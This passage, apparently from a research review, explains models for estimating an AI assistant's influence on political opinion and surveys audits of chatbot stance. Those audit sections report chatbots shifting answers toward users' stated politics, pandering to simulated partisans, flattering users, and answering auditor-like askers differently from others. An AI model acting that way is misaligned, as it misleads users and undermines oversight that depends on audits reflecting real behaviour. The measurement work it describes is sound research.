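More topics cannot make up for too few sources, however. Since Y = GZ, everyone's opinions are mixtures of the same few stances, so with ten sources the data contain at most ten independent patterns, even over a thousand topics. A person's weights have a unique solution if the data on everyone they might listen to have rank at least equal to the number of weights. With ten sources, we can therefore estimate at most ten weights per person, and topics beyond the tenth only average out noise.

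An analyst who doesn't know who listens to whom can again assume sparsity and look for the D with the fewest non-zero weights. If a person hears k other people and s sources, the solution is unique when the data on those sources and any 2k candidate people have rank at least s + 2k − 1. Wai and colleagues derive a simpler guide for very large groups with well-placed sources: the number of sources should be at least twice the largest number of people anyone listens to.

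Two further conditions cause problems when the source is an assistant. First, the analyst must know which sources reach which people, so they need to know who is exposed to the assistant. Second, the proof behind the guide relies on an inequality that can hold only if people give the fixed sources more than half of the weight they don't keep for themselves. Recovery also worked in simulations where the average share was a little under half, so this condition is stricter than necessary, but it would be a bold assumption about how people form political opinions.

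### How many sources the simulations needed

The main simulations had 60 ordinary people, each listening to about six others, with no noise and twice as many topics as sources. When the analyst knew all the links, about 20 sources were enough to recover the weights among people. Without that knowledge, similar accuracy required about 40. When each person heard exactly five sources, rather than a random number, the error (the sum of squared mistakes in the weights divided by the sum of the squared true weights) fell below 0.001 with 33 or more sources. Networks in which everyone has a similar number of contacts needed fewer sources than networks with a few very popular people, which is discouraging for social media because its networks tend to be of the second kind.

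Wai and colleagues also simulated opinions on a real friendship network, taken from Reed College's Facebook data. They made 180 students fixed sources and estimated the weights among 666 others. The error was 0.1035, and the estimated network kept the two visible clusters of the original. This shows that the calculation works at a realistic size when people follow the averaging model exactly, but it isn't evidence that they do.

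### Only relative weights are identifiable

Even with plenty of sources and topics, settled opinions leave one quantity open for each person. Write s for the person's self-weight. At rest, their opinion x equals sx plus the weighted opinions of everyone else they hear. Moving sx to the other side and dividing by 1 − s gives

x = Σⱼ [wⱼ / (1 − s)] xⱼ, summed over everyone but the person themselves.

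The weights affect settled opinions only through the ratios wⱼ/(1 − s). If a person halves all the weights they give to others and adds the difference to their self-weight, their opinion settles in the same place. In terms of jumps from person to person, self-weight is the chance of staying put for a turn, which delays the end of the jumps but doesn't change where they end.

Take two people who each listen to an assistant at 1 and a broadcaster at 0, and who both start at 0:

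| | Weight on self | Weight on assistant | Weight on broadcaster | Opinion after one round | Settled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Second person | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Both people give the assistant a quarter of the weight they don't keep, so both settle at 0.25 on this topic, and their settled opinions would match on any other topic too, even though the second person's b is three times the first's. Settled opinions therefore give only an upper bound on b, here 0.25, which b reaches if the person keeps no weight.

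Wai and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to missing information about how fast people interact. They deal with it by fixing everyone's self-weight at a chosen value, usually zero, and reporting relative weights. A reader who mistakes a relative weight for a one-round influence weight will overstate b, by a factor of five for the first person in the table. Opinions tracked over time contain the missing information, so even two or three survey waves taken while opinions are still moving can usefully supplement data on settled opinions.

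Settled opinions can't be used to estimate the one-round weight b, but they can be used to estimate long-run influence, because G is the same for every set of weights that fits. They can also be used to estimate the long-run counterfactual shift, provided the analyst can say what would have taken the assistant's place. For example, if each person in the table kept the assistant's weight for themselves, both would settle at 0 without the assistant, so the assistant shifts each of them by 0.25.

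An analyst who wants only long-run influence can also avoid working out who listens to whom. Regressing each person's settled opinions on the sources' stances across topics estimates that person's row of G directly. This still requires as many topics as sources, but it doesn't require dozens of sources. The result doesn't separate people who use the assistant from people who hear about it from friends.

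### Waiting for opinions to settle

If people meet at random and at least two sources disagree, opinions never settle, so Wai and colleagues use the average of many readings in place of a settled opinion. *The Social System Identification Problem* (2015), a preliminary version of the work, points out that the analyst needs to know only how many readings there are, not their dates or order. The average improves as readings accumulate, and it improves faster if they are far apart in time, because readings taken close together largely repeat each other. The Reed College simulation used 500,000 readings per topic, far more than any survey could collect.

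All the readings must come from after the initial drift has ended. Without stubbornness, A and B from the opening example take about 130 rounds to come within 0.01 of their resting point. If a round is a day, that is more than four months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model and changed its stance. Stopping early gives a plausible but wrong estimate. An analyst who treated A's opinion after ten rounds as settled would estimate the assistant's long-run influence at 0.39 instead of 1, and would attribute the remaining 0.61 to a nonexistent source whose opinion is 0.

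Opinions settle faster when people are more stubborn. With a stubbornness of 0.5, A and B move about half of the remaining distance to their final opinions in each round and have nearly settled after six or seven rounds. Ghaderi and Srikant find that settling can be very slow when the only stubborn person in a network is just slightly stubborn.

### When the assistant is the only source

If the assistant is the only fixed source, everyone settles at its stance whatever weight they give it, as A and B do without stubbornness. The table B then has a single column, G is a column of ones, and adding topics only adds copies of that stance. Using behaviour instead of opinions does not help either. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proves that everyone still converges to the single fixed opinion when people express their views as random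 yes-or-no actions.

Real populations still disagree, so either opinions have not settled or other anchors exist. Adding newspapers, parties and broadcasters to Z helps only if their pattern of stances across topics differs from the assistant's. If the assistant and a newspaper take the same position on every topic, the data determine their combined influence but not each one's share.

An assistant that always takes the middle position between two parties is just as hard to measure. Someone who gives a weight of 0.4 to each party and 0.2 to the assistant settles on exactly the same opinion as someone who gives 0.5 to each party and never uses the assistant. Training an assistant to be balanced may therefore make its influence impossible to recover from settled opinions, even if that influence is large. The analyst can check for this problem before collecting any opinions by regressing the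 assistant's stances on those of the other sources. If the other sources' stances predict the assistant's almost perfectly, the estimate of its influence will be very sensitive to noise.

### Innate opinions as further sources

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people's innate opinions also act as anchors. Ghaderi and Srikant reduce this to the same problem by giving each stubborn person a source that only they listen to, fixed at their innate opinion. The person gives this source weight λ and multiplies their other weights by 1 − λ. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) covers networks in which some people's opinions never change and others are only partly anchored.

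When people have private sources, their settled opinions reflect how strongly the assistant influences them, which is why A settles at 0.074 instead of 1 in the stubborn version of the example. If everyone has the same innate opinion u, a person's settled opinion is u + g(z − u), where g is the assistant's long-run influence on them, so one topic is enough to find g.

When innate opinions differ, as they usually do, the analyst needs data on many topics. With a thousand stubborn people and one assistant, there are 1,001 sources, so without further assumptions the analyst needs at least 1,001 topics and everyone's innate opinion on each. Sparsity reduces this number, but Ravazzi and colleagues show that the reduction depends heavily on stubbornness. In the bound they cite, if everyone is equally stubborn, lowering stubbornness from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies the sufficient number of topics by about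 40, and the number grows without limit as stubbornness approaches zero. The bound also assumes that people's innate opinions are independent of one another, which is rarely true of friends.

The self-weight ambiguity also remains, and here it extends to stubbornness. In A's next opinion, A's innate opinion has a share of 0.5, A's current opinion 0.3, B's 0.15 and the assistant's 0.05. Shares of 0.714, 0, 0.214 and 0.071, in the same order, give A the same settled opinion on every topic. To choose between the two sets, an analyst needs to know λ from other evidence, and Ravazzi and colleagues assume that it is known.

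A more practical option may be to assume that members of a group share an anchor. *Learning Political DNA in the Italian Senate* (2018) used records of key votes to estimate how attached individuals were to their own group and how much rival ideological groups influenced them. If five party positions could stand in for a thousand innate opinions, a study of an assistant would have only six sources, the five positions and the assistant. Six well-chosen topics could then be enough, though a dozen would be better. Individual departures from the party line would become part of the error, and would bias the estimate if they tended to be in the assistant's direction.

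### Finding the fixed sources

So far the analyst has known which sources are fixed. *Detecting Stubborn Behaviors in Influence Networks* (Raineri, Ravazzi and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and needs no information about the network. The method starts from a table of settled opinions, with a row for each topic and a column for each participant. An ordinary person's column is a weighted average of the sources' columns, so the method looks for the smallest set of columns whose weighted averages reproduce all the others to within a chosen tolerance. Those columns belong to the sources, and the weights are estimates of G.

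Without noise, the answer is unique if the sources' opinions across topics are linearly independent and every ordinary person is influenced by at least two sources. The first condition requires at least as many topics as sources. The second is needed because a person with only one source ends up with the same opinions as that source. If someone took all their political views from one AI assistant, for example, you could not tell from the data which of the two was the source. The amount of noise the method is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks as the weaker of a person's two main sources loses influence.

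In simulations with 200 participants, 12 of them fixed, the method identified exactly those 12 when noise was low. When noise was high, it still found all 12 but also mislabelled some other participants as fixed. Stopping early had a similar effect in a group of 100, where the results matched those for settled opinions only after about 24 rounds. Raineri and colleagues leave tests on real data to future work.

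For a study of an assistant, the method's main use would be to find the other fixed sources that belong in Z, such as automated accounts or committed activists. It can select only from the columns in the data. If people also follow a podcast that is missing from the data, no average of the recorded sources reproduces their opinions, and the method will label at least one listener as a source. Unrecorded innate opinions cause the same error on a larger scale, because each stubborn person's innate opinion is another missing source. *Blind Community Detection from Low-rank Excitations of a Graph Filter* (Wai, Segarra and colleagues, 2019) shows that when a few sources with unknown opinions drive the group, settled opinions can still reveal which communities people belong to, but not how much weight they give each other.

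## Estimating the influence of a source whose beliefs are not observed

The methods for settled opinions need data on every source, but outsiders may have none on an assistant whose logs are private. Most research on missing data deals with cases where less is missing. Wu and colleagues still observe a public statement from everyone in every round, and Thompson and colleagues still know the opinion of each available source.

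*Interplay between Topology and Social Learning over Weak Graphs* (Matta, Bordignon and colleagues, 2019) contains the formal result closest to the problem of missing logs. It examines whether an analyst who sees only the audience's beliefs can work out how much influence each unseen source has. The analyst can't use the usual method of comparing data from both ends of a link, as a shorter version, *Learning Graph Influence from Social Interactions* (2020), explains. The influence can still be recovered in some cases, but the analyst has to know in advance what kind of information each source receives and how the source interprets it.

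### Senders, receivers and log-beliefs

The model divides a network into sending groups and receiving groups. Information passes from senders to receivers, but not back or between separate sending groups. Matta and colleagues give the example of a celebrity who doesn't follow their followers. An assistant could be a sending group with one member.

People in the model choose among H hypotheses, such as that a new tax will raise prices by 1 percent or by 2 percent. A belief is a set of probabilities, one for each hypothesis, that sum to one. Each round has two steps:

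1. Everyone receives some private data and applies Bayes's rule. They multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the data would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to sum to one.
2. Everyone takes a weighted average of the logarithms of the updated beliefs they hear, and turns the result back into probabilities.

For any two hypotheses, let ℓᵢ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that person i gives them. Let eᵢ be the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods of i's new data under the two hypotheses. The two steps then combine into

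ℓᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁[ℓ₁(t) + e₁(t+1)] + … + wᵢₙ[ℓₙ(t) + eₙ(t+1)].

This is the DeGroot rule applied to log-ratios instead of opinions, with new evidence added in every round. Averaging log-ratios gives confident sources more influence. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two sources, one that puts a probability at 0.5 and one that puts it at 0.99. DeGroot averaging gives 0.745, while averaging log-ratios gives about 0.91.

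If people average beliefs, someone who hears two sources that are certain of different hypotheses divides their probability between the two in the long run. Matta and colleagues prove that if people average log-beliefs instead, each receiver eventually becomes certain of a single hypothesis, although different receivers can become certain of different ones.

### How quickly a losing hypothesis fades

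Which hypothesis prevails depends on how well each one predicts the senders' data, which the model measures with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average, over many observations, of the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to the probability the hypothesis gave it. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis's probabilities match the true ones, and it grows as the predictions get worse. For example, if 60 percent of the reports a source receives favour a proposal, a hypothesis that predicts 60 percent has a divergence of 0, one that predicts 50 percent has 0.02, and one that predicts 40 percent has 0.08.

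Write d(θ, s) for the divergence between hypothesis θ and the data of sending group s, and gₛ for that group's long-run influence on a particular receiver. The receiver's average divergence for hypothesis θ is

m(θ) = g₁d(θ, 1) + … + g_S d(θ, S),

where S is the number of sending groups. The receiver becomes certain of the hypothesis with the smallest m, written θ*. The logarithm of the receiver's belief in any other hypothesis changes by an average of

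r(θ) = m(θ*) − m(θ)

per round in the long run. This number is negative, so the belief shrinks exponentially.

The receiver's own data don't appear in either formula. Receivers keep taking in new input from senders who never hear them, which dilutes a receiver's own evidence in every round. Its total effect therefore stays bounded, while the senders' evidence accumulates. Matta and colleagues call this "mind control", though receivers don't always adopt a sender's view. In one of their examples, two sending groups promote opposite hypotheses and a third hypothesis lies halfway between. A receiver adopts a group's hypothesis only if that group has more than 0.75 of the long-run influence. In a simulation, a receiver who got 0.645 of its influence from the larger group became certain of the middle hypothesis, which neither group promoted.

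The analyst needs the rate r(θ) as well as the final belief because, in the same example, every influence above 0.75 leads to the same certainty, but stronger influences reach it sooner.

The influences gₛ are the same long-run influences as in the equation for settled opinions, so an analyst can't determine the one-round weight b from them. Matta and colleagues also assume that all members of a sending group receive the same kind of data and interpret it the same way. Each member then has the same divergences, so only the group's total influence affects the receiver. If ten apps run on the same model and give equivalent answers, for example, an analyst could estimate their combined influence but not each app's share.

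### One equation for each hypothesis

Writing out r(θ) gives a linear system in which the influences are the only unknowns:

r(θ) = g₁[d(θ*, 1) − d(θ, 1)] + … + g_S[d(θ*, S) − d(θ, S)] for every hypothesis θ,

g₁ + … + g_S = 1.

The analyst measures r(θ) from the receiver's beliefs and has to know the divergences already. There are H equations of the first kind, but the one for the winning hypothesis says only that 0 = 0. That leaves H − 1 useful equations, plus the one that makes the influences sum to one. With H equations and S unknowns, there can be a unique solution only if

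H ≥ S.

The question must have at least as many possible answers as there are sending groups, so a yes-or-no question allows at most two groups. Adding possible answers makes the question harder for the people in the network but makes their influences easier for an observer to estimate.

Matta and colleagues consider a single question. If people give each source the same weight on several questions, an analyst could combine the equations from those questions, as in the regressions on settled opinions. Each additional question would add up to H − 1 equations, but the analyst would also need to know every sender's divergences on it.

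### Two senders

Matta and colleagues simulate two sending groups whose data have means of 1 and 2, and recover the influences once the simulation has run long enough. In a simple version with an assistant and a broadcaster, each receives one noisy estimate per round of the tax's effect on prices. The assistant's estimates average 1 percent and the broadcaster's average 2 percent, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two hypotheses are that the true average is 1 percent and that it is 2 percent.

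For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means. It is therefore 0 between each sender's data and the hypothesis that matches them, and 0.5 between the data and the other hypothesis. If the assistant has 0.7 of the long-run influence on a person, then

m(1) = 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15,

m(2) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35.

The person becomes certain that the effect is 1 percent, and the logarithm of their belief in 2 percent falls by 0.2 per round. An analyst who doesn't know the assistant's influence g can write this rate as r(2) = 0.5(1 − g) − 0.5g = 0.5 − g. From a measured rate of −0.2, the analyst can then calculate g = 0.7 without data from the assistant or the broadcaster.

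The answer depends on the divergence being 0.5. If the senders' estimates were noisier, with a variance of 2 instead of 1, and everyone allowed for this, the divergence would be 0.25. The log-belief would then fall by only 0.1 per round, and an analyst who still assumed a divergence of 0.5 would estimate the assistant's influence at 0.6.

| Assistant's true influence | True divergence | Change in log-belief per round | Estimate if the analyst assumes 0.5 |
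|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

The analyst could not detect the mistake from the person's beliefs. If the analyst knows only that the two senders are equally informative, a fall of 0.2 per round is compatible with any influence above 0.5. The analyst can then conclude that the assistant has more influence than the broadcaster, but not how much more.

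Even with the right divergences, the estimate needs many rounds to become precise. The senders' data vary randomly, so the measured rate does too. In this example, the standard error of the estimated influence is about 0.76 divided by the square root of the number of rounds, so reaching 0.05 takes about 230 rounds. By then the person's belief in the losing hypothesis is around 10⁻²⁰, which no survey could measure. On a 100-point scale, a belief that starts at 50 would be recorded as zero after about 27 rounds, when the standard error is still about 0.15. Surveying more people helps little if they all hear the same two senders, because their beliefs share the same random variation.

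### Why similar senders can't be told apart

Suppose we add a newspaper whose estimates average 3 percent, and people also consider the hypothesis that the effect is 3 percent. There are now three hypotheses and three senders, so H ≥ S holds, but the influences still can't be recovered. If the assistant, the broadcaster and the newspaper have influences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, a receiver becomes certain that the effect is 2 percent, and the log-beliefs in 1 and 3 percent each fall by 0.5 per round. Influences of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give the same result.

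The reason is that the divergences are squared distances. Let h be the mean that a hypothesis predicts, h* the mean that the winning hypothesis predicts, and a the average of the senders' means, weighted by their influence. Expanding the squares gives

r = (h* − h)[(h* + h)/2 − a].

The influences affect the result only through a, which is 2 in both cases. The rates therefore determine only this one number, however many hypotheses there are. Together with the sum-to-one equation, this gives two useful equations, which are enough to find the influences of at most two senders. Matta and colleagues prove this for any number of senders that share the same bell-curve hypotheses and have different means.

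Their remedy is diversity among the senders. If the divergences have no exact relationship to one another and H ≥ S, the influences have a unique solution for almost all possible values of the divergences, meaning that a set drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of failing. Small differences were enough in one simulation, where three sending groups received data with the same mean but differed slightly in what they thought the hypotheses predicted, with random shifts of about 0.14 in the means. The estimates still converged to the true influences. They also converged in a simulation with data that didn't follow a bell curve.

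The theorem guarantees that the solution is unique, but the estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose that, in the example with three senders, the broadcaster interprets the 1 percent hypothesis as predicting an average of 0.9 instead of 1. Its divergence from that hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.605. The log-belief in 1 percent now falls by 0.563 per round if the broadcaster's influence is 0.6, and by 0.521 if it is 0.2. The analyst can tell the two cases apart, but an error of 0.01 in the measured rate changes the estimate of the broadcaster's influence by almost 0.1. The analyst must also know about the broadcaster's slightly unusual interpretation, because the two cases would look the same if the broadcaster interpreted the hypothesis as predicting 1.

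### Methods that observe everyone's beliefs

Later work removes the need to know the divergences, but only by observing more beliefs. It uses a version of the model in which people gradually discount old evidence:

ℓᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)[wᵢ₁ℓ₁(t) + … + wᵢₙℓₙ(t)] + δeᵢ(t+1).

Here ℓ refers to the beliefs people share publicly, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on new evidence. Because old evidence loses weight over time, beliefs keep fluctuating and never reach certainty, so we don't have to measure probabilities like 10⁻²⁰.

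In *Explainability and Graph Learning from Social Interactions*, Shumovskaia, Ntemos and colleagues (2022) estimate every weight in such a network. The analyst must observe every member's public beliefs and know the divergences, which determine the average evidence each member receives. The calculation resembles the regression on tracked opinions, with log-ratios in place of opinions. In simulations with 30 members and 10 hypotheses, the estimates came close to the true weights and adjusted when the researchers changed the network. They leave to future work the case relevant to an assistant, in which the analyst sees only some members' beliefs.

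Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Influencers in Opinion Formation over Social Graphs*, also observe everyone's public beliefs but don't need to know the divergences. They subtract a running average from each person's log-ratios, which removes the average evidence from the equation, and estimate the weights from what remains. They then use the weights to infer how much evidence each person was receiving.

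The researchers applied this method to three Twitter networks of 20, 26 and 28 accounts, built around Elon Musk, the journalist Maggie Haberman and the columnist Ben Shapiro. They used a language model to score the sentiment of posts about cryptocurrency or the US president, and treated the scores as beliefs. In each network, the method ranked the well-known account as the most central, which is weak evidence that it estimates weights correctly. Nobody knows the true weights, so the researchers compared their results with a network in which users gave equal weight to every account they followed. They also chose the method's settings, including δ, using one of the three networks.

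*Detection of Malicious Agents in Social Learning* (Shumovskaia, Kayaalp and Sayed, 2024) uses the same kind of data to find members whose private evidence supports a different hypothesis from everyone else's. The method can work even when neighbours have persuaded these members to publicly agree with the group.

If an assistant's beliefs are missing from the data, these methods will attribute its influence to its users' private evidence. Suppose δ is 0.1, a user gives the assistant a weight of 0.1, and the assistant always assigns a hypothesis a probability of 0.9. The assistant then adds about 0.2 to the user's log-ratio each round. Because the method multiplies private evidence by δ, it estimates that the user received about 2 units of it per round, which makes the user look unusually well informed. An analyst who knows who uses the assistant could compare the apparent evidence of users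 and non-users, but this apparent evidence also includes the effects of news and everything else outside the network.

### What an assistant would have to satisfy

An analyst could estimate an assistant's influence without observing its beliefs only if the assistant resembled a sender in the model of Matta and colleagues. The assistant would have to influence its users without adapting its views to theirs, and it couldn't take its views from other sources. An assistant that searches the news before answering is a receiver in this model, so an analyst using the equations would attribute its influence to the newspapers it reads.

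The assistant's behaviour would also have to be stable. *Causal Influences over Social Learning Networks* (Kayaalp and Sayed, 2023) defends a similar assumption with the example of a TV channel that consistently supports one candidate. An assistant might be stable until its developer replaces it, but it may give the same answer with the same confidence for months, whereas a sender in the social learning model keeps collecting evidence and grows more confident each round. The assistant's log-belief would then be constant, and its influence would appear only as a slowing of its rivals' effect. For example, if a broadcaster alone would make a log-belief fall by 0.5 per round and it falls by 0.15, then 0.7 of the influence belongs to sources with constant views, and the assistant may be only one of them. If every source has constant views, all the rates are zero and the equations contain no information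 about influence.

A source whose views never change can still have a large effect on other people's beliefs. Kayaalp and Sayed define a person's influence as the change in others' long-run beliefs when that person's belief is held fixed. Estimating it from data with their method requires a record of people's interactions and the network that connects them. In their model without discounting, people who pool their evidence normally become certain of the truth. In an example with two hypotheses, everyone hears everyone else, and one source with a tenth of the total weight always considers the hypotheses equally likely. If each other member receives evidence worth 0.1 per round on average, then by their formula everyone else's long-run belief in the truth is about 0.71 instead of 1. An assistant that always gives a balanced answer could therefore shift opinion considerably by keeping people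 unsure.

The analyst would also have to know how informative the assistant and each of its rivals are, meaning how strongly the information behind their answers favours one hypothesis over another. An engineer can work this out for a sensor from its specifications, but an assistant or a newspaper has no obvious equivalent. In the example with two senders, misjudging informativeness by a factor of two is enough to turn 0.7 into 0.6.

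Finally, the assistant would need to be one of only a few sending groups. Many poll questions have two possible answers, which allows for only the assistant and one other group. Every newspaper, party and broadcaster that people hear would have to belong to that other group, with the same kind of data and the same way of interpreting it.

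## Measuring what an assistant says and who hears it without its logs

An outsider who can't read an assistant's logs can still estimate its stance z(t) by questioning it, and each person's exposure (whether, how often and on which questions they consult it) by asking them how they use it. Errors in either measurement carry over into the estimate of the influence weight b. In Person A's case, setting the stance to 0.5 instead of 1 doubled that estimate.

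### Questioning the assistant

To measure stance, the analyst asks the assistant a fixed set of questions at regular intervals, through the interface the public uses. The analyst then scores the answers and averages the scores for each date. Each question has to be asked more than once per date because the assistant's answers vary at random. If scores on one question have a standard deviation of 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, an average of 64 answers still has a standard error of 0.1.

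Researchers need to start recording an assistant's answers before they need the data. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that researchers can't find out what a model would have answered last week to a question nobody asked it then. Their system, AI Watchman, questions models every week on hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature debated a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. The rate was back to normal a week later, so a quarterly audit would probably have missed the change. A user who gets a refusal has consulted the assistant but heard no stance, so the analyst should treat it as no exposure. Coding it as a stance of 0.5 would make the opinion model pull the user towards the middle.

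A researcher who starts collecting an assistant's answers late may be able to use an existing archive. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes how MIT researchers put more than 12,000 prompts about the US election to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and collected over 16 million responses. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted during those months.

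Developers also change models without announcing it, so a model's name and the date don't fully identify a version. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user raised conspiracy theories or delusional ideas in long conversations with ChatGPT. When the researchers repeated the test two months later through the same programming interface (API) and under the same model name, the model's behaviour had reversed. Repeating a fixed set of questions gives some protection, since a sudden jump in the scores shows roughly when the model changed, and the analyst can give z(t) a new value from that date.

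Most auditors use the API because it takes less work than typing into a chat window. In the same study, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. Because the difference changed direction between two models from the same company, no standard correction can convert API scores into chat scores.

### Scoring the answers

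The assistant's stance, z, has to be on the same scale as people's opinions. Making the assistant choose an answer to the survey question puts it on that scale, but a forced choice can be far from anything users read. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a test in which researchers told two models, through the API, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI replied that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Independent evidence supports that reply. When Princeton researchers asked for voting advice through real ChatGPT accounts, only 2 of 576 answers contained an outright recommendation. An analyst who used the forced choices to set z near the Democratic extreme would overstate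 the distance between the assistant and most people, and so understate b.

Scoring free-form answers to questions that people might really ask is safer, but the raters then become a source of error. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two human graders agreed only moderately on individual behaviours, with a correlation of 0.41, and each agreed more with an AI grader than with the other human. Partisanship among raters may be a smaller problem than expected. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' answers.

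To measure an assistant's stance on a specific issue, such as a carbon tax, the analyst can show raters the survey question and ask which answer the assistant's text supports, and how strongly. A general score for partisan slant doesn't provide this.

### Test accounts and real accounts

A new account shows what the assistant tells a user it has no information about. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested how much answers depend on who is asking. It gave six models the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans and changed only the prompt's description of the person asking.

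| Description of the person asking | Questions on which the answers were closer to Democrats' views |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77 percent |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93 percent |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43 percent |

When the prompt didn't describe the user and the researchers asked the models who was likely asking, 94 percent of the answers named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. A standard audit may therefore measure what the assistant tells people who sound like auditors. Törnberg and Schimmel still regard the left lean in these answers as real, but they don't think it predicts the answers conservative users get. Brazilian researchers tested 21 models and found that all of them shifted towards the user's stated political side, the news agency Agência FAPESP reported.

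Few people mention their party when they ask a question, so these experiments probably exaggerate how much the answers differ between ordinary users. But every user reveals the language they write in, and that can change the answer too. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* summarises a *Nature* study in which raters compared Chinese and English answers to the same political questions about China. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of cases. An audit in English alone would therefore give the wrong stance for a panel whose members use several languages.

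Auditors can also give a test account an artificial history. CyberScoop reports that the States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, questioned Google's AI in a private browsing window and from accounts with a history of visiting election-sceptical websites. This method takes few resources, but auditors have to guess which histories are typical.

### The Princeton audit of real accounts

Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used people's own accounts to audit ChatGPT for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Its researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The audit ran from October 31 to November 3, 2026, just before the midterm elections.

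Participants told the researchers about their party, ideology, voting intentions and use of ChatGPT. The researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, though earlier conversations may have revealed some of it. A browser extension then sent ChatGPT a set of election questions through each participant's account. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to vote for if the cost of living matters most. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Participants could read every answer and hide any part before sharing it.

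Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which setting had produced it. Asking twice with memory off showed how much answers differ by chance. An answer with memory and one without it differed by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers without memory did. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone hardly differed.

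These results are preliminary, and their presentation has already changed. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes a November 9 version in which the researchers highlighted that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The November 18 version reports no substantial differences in sources.

Because this shift is small, giving all users the same assistant stance is a reasonable approximation for short, neutrally worded election questions, provided the analyst relies mainly on people who start far from the assistant. When the range from −3 to +3 is mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.014. If memory brings the assistant 0.014 closer to a user whose opinion is 0.5 away, and the analyst ignores this, the estimate of b is about 3 percent too low. For a user only 0.05 away,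 it is 28 percent too low.

Other uses of ChatGPT might need more than one stance. The researchers wrote the questions, and participants' own wording could have revealed more about their politics. Princeton CITP notes that even with memory off, models can often still see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data. The audit measures the effect of memory, which may be smaller than the full difference between two users' answers.

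### Simulated partisans

Long arguments produced much larger differences in a second audit. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, had a DeepSeek model play five political characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, each in three tones of voice. Without stating their ideology outright, the characters tried to win over ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and Grok in arguments about immigration, election integrity and vaccines. The researchers ran each combination of character and tone 100 times. According to the abstract, the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations and recommended different news sources to different characters.

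After each conversation, the researchers asked the chatbot the same factual questions. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT plainly answered no to the most conservative character about 60 to 70 percent of the time, and to the centrist and liberal characters more than 85 percent of the time. When they asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it answered no to practically every character. Assigning the assistant a single stance would therefore work well in a study of opinions about whether vaccines are harmful, but could fail in a study of trust in elections. The analyst can check this by running the audit with a few contrasting characters before fitting any model. If the characters get different answers, each group of users needs its own z. If the answers follow what each user already thinks, the assistant is no longer a fixed-opinion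 source.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize to real users. Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound, because the characters express their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. GPT-4o is also an old model. Kirgis and colleagues found three times as much harmful behaviour, a category that includes flattering the user, in GPT-4o as in GPT-5 when they tested both in the chat interface.

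The Princeton audit is the better guide to what an assistant tells someone who asks a quick question before voting, while *AI Pandering* is better for someone who argues with it for an hour. How much weight each deserves depends on exposure, meaning how people use the assistant.

### Asking people about their use

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. Its paper, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, reports that 32 percent of chatbot users had asked a chatbot for information directly relevant to their vote, which amounts to 13 percent of all eligible voters. Applying the 32 percent to the whole electorate would overstate exposure by a factor of about two and a half.

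The institute also ran trials with 2,858 people and found that researching political issues with a chatbot increased their knowledge about as much as using a search engine. The trials measured belief in true and false claims, so they don't rule out an effect on opinions. But they suggest that many of those voters might have learned much the same from a search.

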